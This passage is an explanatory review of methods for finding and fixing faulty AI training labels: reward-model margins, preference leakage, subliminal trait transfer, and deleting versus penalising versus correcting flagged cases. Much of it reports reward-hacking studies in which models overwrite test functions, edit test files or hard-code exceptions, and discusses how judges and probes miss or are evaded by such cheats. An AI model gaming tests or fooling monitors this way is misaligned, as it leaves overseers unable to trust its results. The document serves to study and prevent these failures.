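People can correct a labelling model's mistakes, but human labels cost far more. Zhang and colleagues estimate 30 cents for a human label and about a twentieth of a cent for one from GPT-3.5-turbo. The practical problem is finding the cases the model has probably labelled wrongly.

RLTHF looks for them in the disagreements between a reward model and its own training data. GPT-4o first labels every pair of responses. Xu and colleagues then train a reward model r on those labels and compute, for each pair,

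r(response GPT-4o preferred) − r(response GPT-4o rejected)

Most pairs are easy, so the reward model mainly learns the features that decide easy pairs. A large positive margin means that GPT-4o's label agrees with those features. A margin near zero means that the features the reward model learned don't clearly favor either response. A negative margin means that the label contradicts what the reward model learned from the rest of the data.

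The method sorts the pairs by margin. It automatically reverses the labels of the pairs with the most negative margins, and people start labelling just above them. The next reward model trains on the pairs with large margins and on the human labels, each repeated several times so that the easy pairs don't dominate training. It leaves out some of the uncertain pairs in the middle of the ranking. Then the cycle repeats.

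On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels 74.7 per cent of the time. With human labels for 6 per cent of the data, the reward model reached 89.6 per cent agreement. On a dataset of summaries, using 7 per cent of the human labels raised agreement from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. Each human label used this way improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a random pair on the first dataset, and 5.3 times as much on the second.

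The results depended on how the training data were put together as well as on finding the right pairs. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, five rounds of the full method brought the reward model to 87.7 per cent. When Xu and colleagues removed two steps, repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful pairs, it reached only 75.8 per cent, about the same as with no human labels at all. A few hundred corrections can have almost no effect if the training data still contain thousands of uncorrected labels that contradict them.

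Xu and colleagues also trained models with DPO on the finished data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the starting model. With GPT-4o's labels alone, the trained model won 49.2 per cent of comparisons, so training had not improved it. It won 55.7 per cent with human labels throughout and 58.1 per cent with RLTHF. They suggest that RLTHF did better because it discards noisy labels from both humans and GPT-4o.

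RLTHF finds errors that stand out from the rest of the labels. If GPT-4o made the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind, the reward model would learn the mistake as a rule and give those pairs large margins, so they would not be sent to people for review. The one safeguard is a human check of fewer than 0.1 per cent of the pairs, drawn from those with the largest margins. This would catch a misunderstanding of the whole task, but probably not a mistake about a single rare kind of case.

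CoAct sends the target model's answers for review when they are inconsistent, or when they are confident but the prompt is unfamiliar. The target model labels the remaining data itself, using its most common answer as the preferred response and its least common answer as the rejected one.

Reviewing confident answers was worthwhile. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, 83 per cent of the confident answers the method picked out were wrong, compared with 70 per cent when Xu and colleagues picked the least consistent ones. In the final round, training on reviewed cases alone gave 36.4 per cent accuracy. Adding the self-labelled cases raised this to 41.2 per cent, and adding new questions modelled on ones the target model had answered correctly raised it to 43.6 per cent.

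Xu and colleagues give a theorem on when self-labels help. Let N₀ be the number of reviewed labels, N₁ the number of self-labels and ε the share of self-labels that are wrong. If "shortfall" means how far the trained model falls below the best achievable one, then

shortfall with reviewed labels only / shortfall with both ≥ √( 1 + N₁(1 − 2ε)² / N₀ )

With 300 reviewed labels and 3,000 self-labels, the right-hand side is √4.6, or about 2.1, if 20 per cent of the self-labels are wrong. It falls to about 1.2 if 40 per cent are wrong, and at 50 per cent the self-labels add nothing. The theorem assumes that the reviewed labels are all correct and that the errors in the self-labels are random. Systematic errors do not cancel out in a large dataset the way random ones tend to.

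The "human" reviewer in these experiments was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers. GPT-5 did about as well without them, which the researchers take as evidence that a strong model can replace people. This is good evidence for mathematics and physics problems with one right answer, but little evidence for failures such as sycophancy, where the hard part is agreeing on what counts as a failure.

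### Errors that the detector and the labelling model share

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. TS-Align trains the student to agree with the teacher in each round, and the correlation between their scores rose from round to round. This makes the student a better substitute for the teacher but less able to catch the teacher's mistakes.

Shared errors can spoil the audit of unflagged cases too. In the earlier example, 0.276 per cent of the unflagged cases were failures, and an audit of 1,085 had a 95 per cent chance of including one. Suppose, though, that the labelling model recognises only a fifth of the failures that the detector missed, because both are language models reading the same text and the same replies look fine to both. The chance that the audit reports no failures is then

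(1 − 0.00276 × 0.2)¹⁰⁸⁵ ≈ 0.55

so more than half of such audits would come back clean.

Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the labelling model evidence that the detector didn't have. For the spreadsheet claim, a modest model with the tool log is a better check than a much stronger one without it. Developers can also use two models from different families, or have people check some of the cases that both models passed. Human review is the most expensive of these checks, but the only one that doesn't depend on another language model.

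### Judges that favour models trained on related data

After retraining, developers often use a language model to judge whether the target model has improved. If that judge is related to the labelling model, its verdict may be biased. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines three such relationships. The judge and the labeller can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (through fine-tuning or training on its output), or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

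To measure the bias, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another on open-ended questions. Their score compares two judges. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let A(i) be the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. The score is

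½ × [ (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j) ]

If the students are evenly matched, a score of 20 per cent means each judge gives its own student a 60 per cent win rate and the other judge's student 40 per cent.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a second student model. A score near zero does not prove that the judges are fair, because the score only measures how far the two judges differ. It would still be zero if GPT-4o and Llama both preferred the same student for its style.

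| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The kind of label also seems to matter. The score was 23.6 per cent when the large model wrote responses for SFT, and 5.2 per cent when it only chose between existing responses for DPO. The label and the training method both changed, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. But a model that picks between other models' responses has much less chance to pass on its style than one that writes the responses itself.

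Style explains much of the bias. The judges were little better than chance at recognising their own students' responses, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove stylistic habits, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The bias was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming. It also grew steadily with the share of training data that the related model had written, with no threshold below which it vanished.

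Li and colleagues tested ways to reduce GPT-4's bias towards its student models, and most had little effect. On cases that people had already judged, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students than it wrongly favoured their rivals. The difference was 17.8 points without any fix. It was 18.3 after changing the prompt, 15.6 after asking for step-by-step reasoning, and 18.7 after paraphrasing the responses. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

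TS-Align's win rates may partly reflect this bias. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets used to train the teacher, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the final models. The gains are probably not all due to bias, because human raters comparing replies to a sample of instructions preferred the second-round model to the original by 63 to 36 per cent. For the final test, a developer would do better to use people or a judge from a different model family than the labelling model.

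### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Preference leakage is a bias in the judge, but the labelling model can also change the target model itself, through data that seem unrelated to the change. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) generated sequences of numbers with a model that preferred owls. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

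Filtering did not prevent this. In the usual version of the experiment, the researchers discard every completion that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers, so neither a person nor a judge model would object to what is left. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared the same base model, as when GPT-4.1 generates data for another copy of GPT-4.1. According to Nature Asia, they also said that the mechanism was unclear and that traits such as a favourite animal are simple. More complicated traits might behave differently.

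Later work found further limits, at least in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied how the student trains. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r sets how complex it can be. The animal preferences transferred best at middling ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and did not transfer at all when the researchers trained all the weights. Llama 3.1 did not acquire any preference, even though it had the same base model as its teacher.

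The system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation, mattered just as much. Before training on the number sequences, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals. After rank-32 LoRA training on numbers from a copy that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but only 12.9 per cent with an empty one. Switching off the LoRA correction at just the word "Qwen" in the system prompt used in training almost removed the preference.

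Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA settings. That may be right for the models they tested, but it offers limited reassurance about retraining on a stronger model's labels. Many developers use LoRA, including the TS-Align researchers, who used it at rank 8. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the results. Both groups mostly studied models' favourite animals.

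A labelling model with an unwanted trait could write thousands of sound corrections and still pass the trait to the target model. Checking the corrections one by one would not reveal it. Present evidence suggests that choosing a labelling model with a different base from the target's should prevent this, as should training all the target's weights, at least in open models. Developers can also test the retrained model for traits they know the labelling model has. These tests should use the system prompt from training, because the wolf preference in Nief and colleagues' study would have been easy to miss with any other.

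### Does the labelling model have to be stronger?

Using a labelling model from another family can weaken the target model's reasoning. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data from a model of similar size but a different family, and Qwen3-1.7B's average score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 points. Their method instead has the target model write its own training data.

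Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can often recognise a harmful request but comply anyway because their training rewarded following instructions. So they add a line to each harmful prompt, labelling it as harmful and instructing the model to refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts as usual. The researchers discard any response that Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, grades as unsafe, remove the added line from the remaining examples, and run SFT on them.

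Their argument for self-written data is about how far training has to move the model. Let p be the target model's distribution over responses to a prompt, α the share of its responses that the classifier accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of those accepted responses, so that p⁺ = p/α for each of them. For any other source r of accepted responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r log( r / (α p⁺) ) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

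The first term is the smallest KL possible for a source that gives only accepted responses. If the classifier accepts 20 per cent of the model's responses, this term is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The second term is the extra KL from imitating another source, and it is zero only when r is the model's own accepted responses. The result applies directly to harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the added line changes the distribution, so ThinkSafe's data stays closer to the original model than a teacher's would only if that change is small enough. A smaller KL means that training has less to change, but it doesn't guarantee a better model.

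ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on the HarmBench test from 38.2 to 9.6 per cent and raised its average on reasoning tests from 74.5 to 77.2 per cent. SafeChain, a rival method, used the same prompts with responses from DeepSeek-R1, a teacher with 685 billion parameters. It raised the rate of harmful responses to 43.7 per cent and lowered the reasoning average to 73.9 per cent. ThinkSafe had the best overall safety score in six of seven comparisons. In the seventh, a method with a larger teacher was safer but lost more reasoning ability.

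Much of ThinkSafe's improvement seems to come from the added line, which indicates which prompts are harmful so that the target model doesn't have to work this out. The results therefore don't show that the target model is simply a better teacher than a stronger model. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own responses without the added line, using SafeChain's rule of keeping a prompt only if all five sampled responses to it pass the classifier. That rule favours prompts that are easy to handle safely, and this training brought no improvement either. The average rate of safety failures was 21.3 per cent, against 19.6 before training and 4.5 with ThinkSafe.

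ThinkSafe used Llama-Guard-3 both to filter the training data and to score harmfulness on the three harmful-request tests. A kind of harm that Llama-Guard-3 doesn't detect could therefore enter the training data and be missed in the results. The tests of reasoning and over-refusal used other scorers. ThinkSafe also builds its dataset only once and doesn't use a detector to find the target model's failures.

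The method suggests a way to correct the spreadsheet failure without a stronger model. Whenever the log records an error, the developer can tell the target model that the file did not open and have it rewrite its reply. The target model can write an honest reply once it has that information. On a harder mathematics problem, though, a model told that its answer is wrong may still be unable to find the right one.

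*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the opposite arrangement, with a supervisor weaker than the target model. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and later chose between pairs of solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from both. SFT on the smaller model's solutions worked fairly well, and the larger model became more accurate than the smaller one. DPO on the smaller model's choices then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger model worse.

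The proposed explanation involves β, the setting that keeps a DPO-trained model close to its starting point. A small β worked best with perfect comparisons because it let the model change a lot. When the comparisons were unreliable, it also let the model learn the supervisor's mistakes, and only a large β gave any improvement. But a large β prevented the big changes needed to remove errors that the starting model had already picked up from the weak solutions.

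Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the SFT data. It splits the data in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers for the half it did not see, because it would tend to repeat memorised mistakes on its own half. The weak supervisor compares each new answer with the old one, and up to 15 per cent of the answers per round are replaced with new ones it prefers. A fresh copy of the original pre-trained model is then trained on the repaired data, so it doesn't inherit the previous model's errors.

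Ye and colleagues note that the data improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. That holds if the new answers are about as good as the old ones. More generally, suppose that in a cases the old answer is right and the new one wrong, that in b cases it is the other way round, and that the supervisor picks the right answer with probability q. Ignoring the 15 per cent limit, the number of correct answers changes by

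qb − (1 − q)a

which is positive only if q > a/(a + b). With 300 cases of the first kind and 200 of the second, the supervisor has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time. If the new answers are better on the whole, it can be right less than half the time and the data will still improve. Replacing old answers without any comparison made performance worse.

Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings where weak models were the supervisors, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. It also beat DPO when people supervised, with a minute or two to write each answer and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another later replaced that with the model's correct explanation. In both rounds, workers chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence more than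 20 per cent of the time.

The experiment had no detector and did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which might cope better than DPO. Ye and colleagues found that the hurried workers' comparisons behaved more like reliable ones than like the weak model's, so the human study is a fairly easy test. RLTHF gives some further evidence that a weaker labelling model can be good enough if something else corrects its labels. GPT-4o mini's labels on the two datasets were 2.6 and 5.6 points less accurate than GPT-4o's, but the difference fell to under half a point on both after people had labelled 10 per cent of the data.

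Asking the labelling model only to rank responses, and training with DPO, seems to pass on less of its style. But Ye and colleagues found that DPO was the least robust method when rankings are often wrong. Before choosing which kind of label to use, a developer can have people check a few hundred of the labelling model's rankings. If many are wrong, the rankings are probably better used to decide which demonstrations to replace.

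## Should a flagged case be removed, penalised or corrected?

Once the labelling model confirms that a flagged response is a failure, the developer can delete it from the training data, keep it and attach a penalty, or replace it with a better one. Researchers have mostly tested these options two at a time. Deletion works well when it removes failures before the target model has learned from them. Once the model has started to fail on its own, penalties have often worked better than deletion, but they can do more damage to its other skills. In the largest comparison of correction with deletion, correcting failures instead of deleting them made almost no difference, although correction ought to teach the model the most.

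### What each choice does to the training signal

If the developer deletes a response in which the assistant falsely claims to have checked a spreadsheet, training does not act on that claim directly. The claim becomes less likely only if training makes other responses more likely. Deletion may be enough when the response came from another model, because the target model then never learns to imitate it. It does much less to prevent a false claim that the target model already makes.

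A penalty is a single number applied to the whole response, so it makes a polite opening less likely along with the false claim. Over many examples, the harm to polite openings mostly cancels out because they also appear in responses that aren't penalised. But the penalty doesn't show which sentence was wrong or what the assistant should have written.

A written correction supplies both. It takes more work by the labelling model, and the target model may learn the errors and habits in the labelling model's text. A correction is also off-policy, so it is hard to use in reinforcement learning, where the target model learns from its own samples.

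A small example shows how deletion and penalties differ in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a response to a coding task earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. Of four responses, one solves the problem, one passes the tests by cheating, and two fail. The table shows each response's reward minus the group mean, before dividing by the standard deviation.

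| Response | No intervention | Cheat deleted | Cheat penalised by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.25 |
| Cheat | +1.5 | none | −0.75 |
| Each failed attempt | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

Both interventions stop rewarding cheating, but only the penalty discourages it, and only when another response solves the task honestly. Because the penalty equals the reward for success, a penalised cheat earns the same as a failed response. If the other three responses had all failed, all four would have earned 0.5, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the penalty.

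### Deletion against penalties in reinforcement learning

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a coding task of this kind in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Their first, smaller experiment on it, run in December 2025, remains the most direct comparison of the two interventions.

In the December experiment, the target model was Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, and the candidate pool was 992 medium and hard programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by writing its own. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09 per cent of responses. It learned to do this after about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. By the end of training, it replaced the function without solving the problem in about 79 per cent of test responses, and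 solved the problem but still replaced the function in another 14 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the training with a detector, and either deleted flagged responses from the update or took 3 points off their reward. They tried four kinds of detector:

- a perfect one, which ran the full set of real tests and flagged code that passed only its own version
- the perfect one with some of its verdicts flipped at random, so that it was right 90 or 70 per cent of the time
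- a linear probe on the model's activations
- a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a written description of cheating

With the perfect detector, penalising flagged cases held cheating at about 0 per cent, and deleting them held it at 0.9 per cent. Both resulting models were better at programming than a model trained with no loophole. This surprised the researchers, who could not explain it.

Deleting flagged cases did not fully prevent cheating, even though no successful cheat contributed to training. The model probably learned to cheat from responses that solved the problem but also replaced run_tests(). The detector didn't count these as cheating, because the code was correct, so they kept their full reward. Training on them made the model write fake test functions more often, including on problems it could not solve, where they were real cheats. Penalising flagged cases avoided this,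 probably because each penalty discouraged the same habit that the correct responses were reinforcing.

Deletion also did worse than penalties with imperfect detectors. Across all the detectors, cheating rose above 20 per cent in four runs with deletion and one with penalties. Each condition had only three runs, so these counts are rough.

The single penalty run that failed used the detector with 90 per cent accuracy, and the arithmetic explains why. A cheat earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, so on average it earned

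0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5. Cheating therefore still paid better than failing, although the detector caught nine cheats in ten. In general, if success pays C points and the detector has a true positive rate of t, a penalty P makes cheating worse than failing only when

P > C / t

Here that is 3.33 points. A penalty of 4 would have brought the average for a cheat down to −0.1.

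Whether the model cheats also depends on how often it can solve problems honestly. If it solves a share s of problems of a given kind, and the detector wrongly flags a tenth of its honest attempts, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 0.3 on average. This exceeds the 0.8 earned by cheating only when s is above 20 per cent, so cheating earns more on harder problems. Wong and colleagues' later experiments are consistent with this. Without any detector, all of their training runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60 per cent of runs on an easier set. Adding problems that the model can already solve fairly often may therefore reduce cheating as much as a somewhat better detector would.

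### What false flags and a failing judge cost

A larger penalty also does more harm when the detector flags honest responses by mistake, because the model learns to avoid whatever those responses have in common, which may be good programming. Deletion does less harm in these cases, since the model loses an example but doesn't learn to avoid it. In the December experiment, the models trained with deletion scored 2.3 percentage points higher at programming than those trained with penalties at the same detector accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points).

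Deleting flagged responses becomes harmful when the detector flags too many. In one run, the probe removed more than half of the responses in each batch. Correct solutions were already scarce, so the few cheating responses it missed had a large effect on the remaining data, and cheating became dominant within a few training steps.

The judge model identified cheating with 67 per cent accuracy on responses collected beforehand, but with about 50 per cent accuracy on those the target model wrote during training. It caught about 85 to 95 per cent of cheats but also flagged a great many honest responses. Penalising the flagged responses was still enough to protect against cheating, whereas two of the three runs that deleted them ended in cheating. With the judge, both interventions left the model markedly worse at programming than they did with the perfect detector or the probe.

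Detector accuracy fell by about 16 points during training in the runs where cheating became common, but hardly changed in the others. One run that deleted the responses flagged by the judge shows how this can happen. The judge was poor at assessing long responses, and the target model's responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens. The judge began to flag nearly everything, and almost all of the few responses it did not flag were cheats. The model may have been learning to write responses the judge could not assess, or the responses may have grown for some other reason. The researchers had too few runs to tell.

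The 2026 study had ten runs per condition and trained for twice as long, and its results were worse. With an ordinary penalty from either a probe or a judge, most runs still ended in cheating. The December probe had prevented cheating in all three penalty runs, but it was trained on examples of cheating on the same kind of programming problem, whereas the later probe was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheats from their own earlier runs, it again suppressed cheating.

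They also varied the strength of the penalty. Small or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop cheating. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution and rose in proportion to the probe's or judge's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed, with the model giving almost only wrong answers. For probes, they now recommend deleting flagged cases because, unlike penalties, deletion did not teach the model to change the activations the probe read. Deletion did not prevent cheating altogether, and it brought no benefit with judges.

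Deletion with a probe was also tested on two other tasks, along with a lower detection threshold and easier problems. On medical questions, this combination reduced sycophantic answers by 22.4 points compared with no detector, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. On writing short biographies, it reduced made-up facts by only 9 points, and a penalty would have done slightly better than deletion. The choice between deletion and a penalty therefore still depends on the task and the detector, and nobody has a general rule for it.

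### Deleting failures before the model learns them

All of these experiments started with a model that had discovered the cheat itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead studies cheating that is already present in the training data. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must reach a target number using each of the given numbers once. The model works with a solution file and a test file, and can cheat by editing the test or changing the puzzle. A program can check exactly whether the original puzzle was solved, so the researchers knew which responses were cheats.

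Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as developers commonly do, kept only those that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of the remaining 15,599, fewer than 200, were cheats. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it sometimes rewrote the test so that it always passed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when it was trained with reinforcement learning alone. When it was first given supervised fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, the same reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate to 96 per cent.

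Khalifa and colleagues then compared several remedies for this model. Deleting the cheats before SFT kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. Leaving the cheats in the SFT data and penalising cheating later, by awarding 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 points instead of 1, also worked fairly well. Cheating fell below 20 per cent while the share of solved puzzles kept rising, and larger penalties worked better. Prompt instructions not to tamper with the tests stopped the cheating faster, but the stricter version reduced the share of solved puzzles to zero.

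Deleting the cheats and penalising them both worked, but they require different information. To delete them, the developer has to check every solution against the true answer once, whereas penalising them requires a detector that runs on every response throughout training. Detection was easy in this task because every cheat changed a file, which a simple comparison of the files would reveal.

Real detectors are less reliable. One that caught 74 per cent of the cheats, the rate in the earlier worked example, would have left about 50 in the SFT data, or 0.3 per cent of it. Khalifa and colleagues tested shares between 5 and 20 per cent on three smaller models. Models trained on a higher share of cheats started cheating earlier, and even 5 per cent was enough to make most of the models cheat. It is unknown whether 0.3 per cent would be harmless.

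### When deletion leaves the reasoning behind

Removing flagged cases can fail even when the detector misses nothing. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) removed every example of cheating from a dataset and trained a model on the rest, and the model cheated more afterwards.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write a special exception for the wrong one. To generate training data, they added a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing such exceptions, which it did 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten responses to each problem, chose ones without exceptions, and removed any remaining cheats with a judge model and by reading the responses themselves. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini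 on these honest solutions without the system prompt.

On new problems of the same kind, the resulting model cheated significantly more often than the original, and nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on nothing but cheats. Keeping the system prompt in the training data reduced cheating, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

Azarbal and colleagues point to the reasoning that came before the answers. In one response, the model has to return the smallest of three numbers and notices that a test expects the wrong one. It considers adding a condition to get around the error, then writes a correct solution. The judge approves the response because the code contains no cheat. But the model mentioned the test cases in half of the chains of thought in the dataset, and in about a third it said it intended to pass them. Training on these responses without the system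 prompt taught the model to think this way unprompted. On a new problem, the same thoughts could lead it to cheat.

A second possibility is subliminal learning. To test this, they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, though, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. Subliminal learning mostly fails between different base models, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

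Among other objections, readers of the post said that the filter might have missed some cheats. The researchers replied, fairly convincingly, that the dataset had only 146 examples, that they had searched it by hand and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed, and that they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

Another reader suggested that the filter had changed the mix of problems. Some problems give a model little opportunity to cheat, so a model that talks about cheating and then doesn't is already behaving about as badly as it can. If the filter mostly kept such problems, the dataset would favour models inclined to cheat. Choosing from ten samples reduces this bias, because most problems will have at least one honest solution among them, but doesn't remove it.

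The comparison with training on pure cheats also drew criticism, because that training had kept the system prompt. A model trained this way may learn to cheat when told to rather than unasked, so the main comparison probably overstates the effect. One commenter also noted that the training and test problems were not really from the same distribution, since the researchers had filtered the responses only in training.

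The missing experiment is training on the code without the reasoning. If the reasoning is responsible for the effect, most of the effect should disappear. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this experiment would be valuable. Hu, Wright and colleagues provide some related evidence in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, and found that this training could raise or lower the rate of reward hacking. Text about a failure can therefore apparently affect behaviour without including an example of the failure.

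Azarbal and colleagues are almost certain that their mechanism does not explain why today's leading models cheat. It still matters for the retraining loop because developers often generate data under one prompt and train under another. ThinkSafe does this with good results, deleting its instruction to refuse before training. Deleting an instruction makes the model safer or less safe depending on what the instruction encouraged. A developer who provokes failures with a special prompt and keeps only the good responses should either delete suspicious reasoning as well as bad answers or keep the prompt during training.

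### Correcting labels instead of deleting them

The largest comparison of deletion with correction uses human preference data. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched the HH-RLHF dataset for pairs in which people had preferred the wrong reply. In one pair they found, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The reply labelled as better suggests trying it out first, while the other suggests taking a bus or a taxi.

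Their detector looks for labels that clash with those of similar conversations. It shows a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, a conversation with both replies and measures the probability it gives to the recorded choice. It then measures this again with a similar conversation and its label placed in front as an example:

shift = log P(label | example, conversation) − log P(label | conversation)

The method averages the shift over the 15 most similar conversations and compares the result with those neighbours' own averages. Extreme values in either direction are suspicious. A large fall means that the model assigned the label a fairly high probability until it was shown how people had labelled similar cases. A large rise usually means that the model initially assigned the label a very low probability, which left a lot of room for the examples to raise it.

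Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs, about 5 per cent of the data. They used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each flagged pair with the neighbour that had most lowered the label's probability, and to judge whether either label was wrong. The model marked the flagged pair as wrong 32.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.9 per cent for pairs chosen at random. Including neighbours, it marked 3,873 pairs as wrong.

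They then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the data. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the recorded choice. For the last column, the researchers first corrected or removed the errors that the same method found in the test set.

| Version | What changed | Training pairs | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | Nothing | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% |
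| Confirmed errors deleted | 3,830 pairs removed | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| All flagged pairs deleted | 8,344 pairs removed, no arbitrator | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| Confirmed errors corrected | 2,890 labels reversed, 974 pairs removed | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% |

Correction scores highest, but it beats doing nothing by only 0.5 to 0.6 points, and deletion by less. The lead over deletion is doubtful because the researchers changed their training software partway through, and the run with confirmed errors deleted used the older version. On that version, the corrected data scored 68.55 and 69.48 per cent, slightly below deletion. The two runs on corrected data differ by 0.4 points on the original test, which is most of the gain the table reports.

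A further comparison, with five runs per version, found a difference of 0.15 points between corrected and uncleaned data on the repaired test. This comparison understates the effect because all the runs shared their first 1,000 steps and used different data only for the last 254. On the 142 test pairs whose labels the researchers had reversed, the corrected data did better in every run, by 3.6 points on average. The effect is real but amounts to about five pairs, and the same detector and arbitrator had picked out all 142.

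### Why cleaning the labels changed so little

The simplest reason is that the method repaired only a small share of the faulty pairs. The confirmed errors are 2.4 per cent of the dataset. If 14.9 per cent of all pairs are faulty, as the random sample suggests, that is about 24,000 pairs, and the method found roughly a sixth of them.

Wrong labels also do less harm in DPO than one might expect, as long as they are a minority. At the start of training, a correct pair and a reversed pair push the model's preferences equally hard in opposite directions. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the net push towards the right preference is proportional to

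(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε

When ε is 14.9 per cent, the net push is 0.70. Correcting the confirmed errors lowers ε to about 12.6 per cent and raises the net push to 0.75, while deleting them raises it to 0.74. The model was already moving in the right direction, and either method makes it move slightly faster. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the errors are spread evenly over the data.

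Song and colleagues found that training on wrong labels did not reliably make the model reproduce them. After 1,200 steps on the uncleaned data, the model favoured the recorded choice for 71 per cent of a clean sample but only 41 per cent of the confirmed errors, although it had trained on both. It had learned from the many correct labels what people generally prefer, and it applied this to the mislabelled cases.

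The test labels are noisy too. The arbitrator judged the recorded answer wrong in 18.4 per cent of randomly chosen test pairs. If those judgements are correct, a real improvement of one point would show up as only about 0.63 points, because a better model loses credit wherever the recorded answer is wrong. But the arbitrator's judgements are open to dispute. When the researchers gave 448 test comparisons to models from three companies, all three agreed on only 48 per cent.

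An unreliable arbitrator matters more for correction than for deletion. Suppose a share q of the pairs that a developer acts on really are wrong. Deleting them lowers the dataset's error rate whenever

q > ε

that is, whenever they are worse than average. Reversing their labels lowers it only when

q > ½

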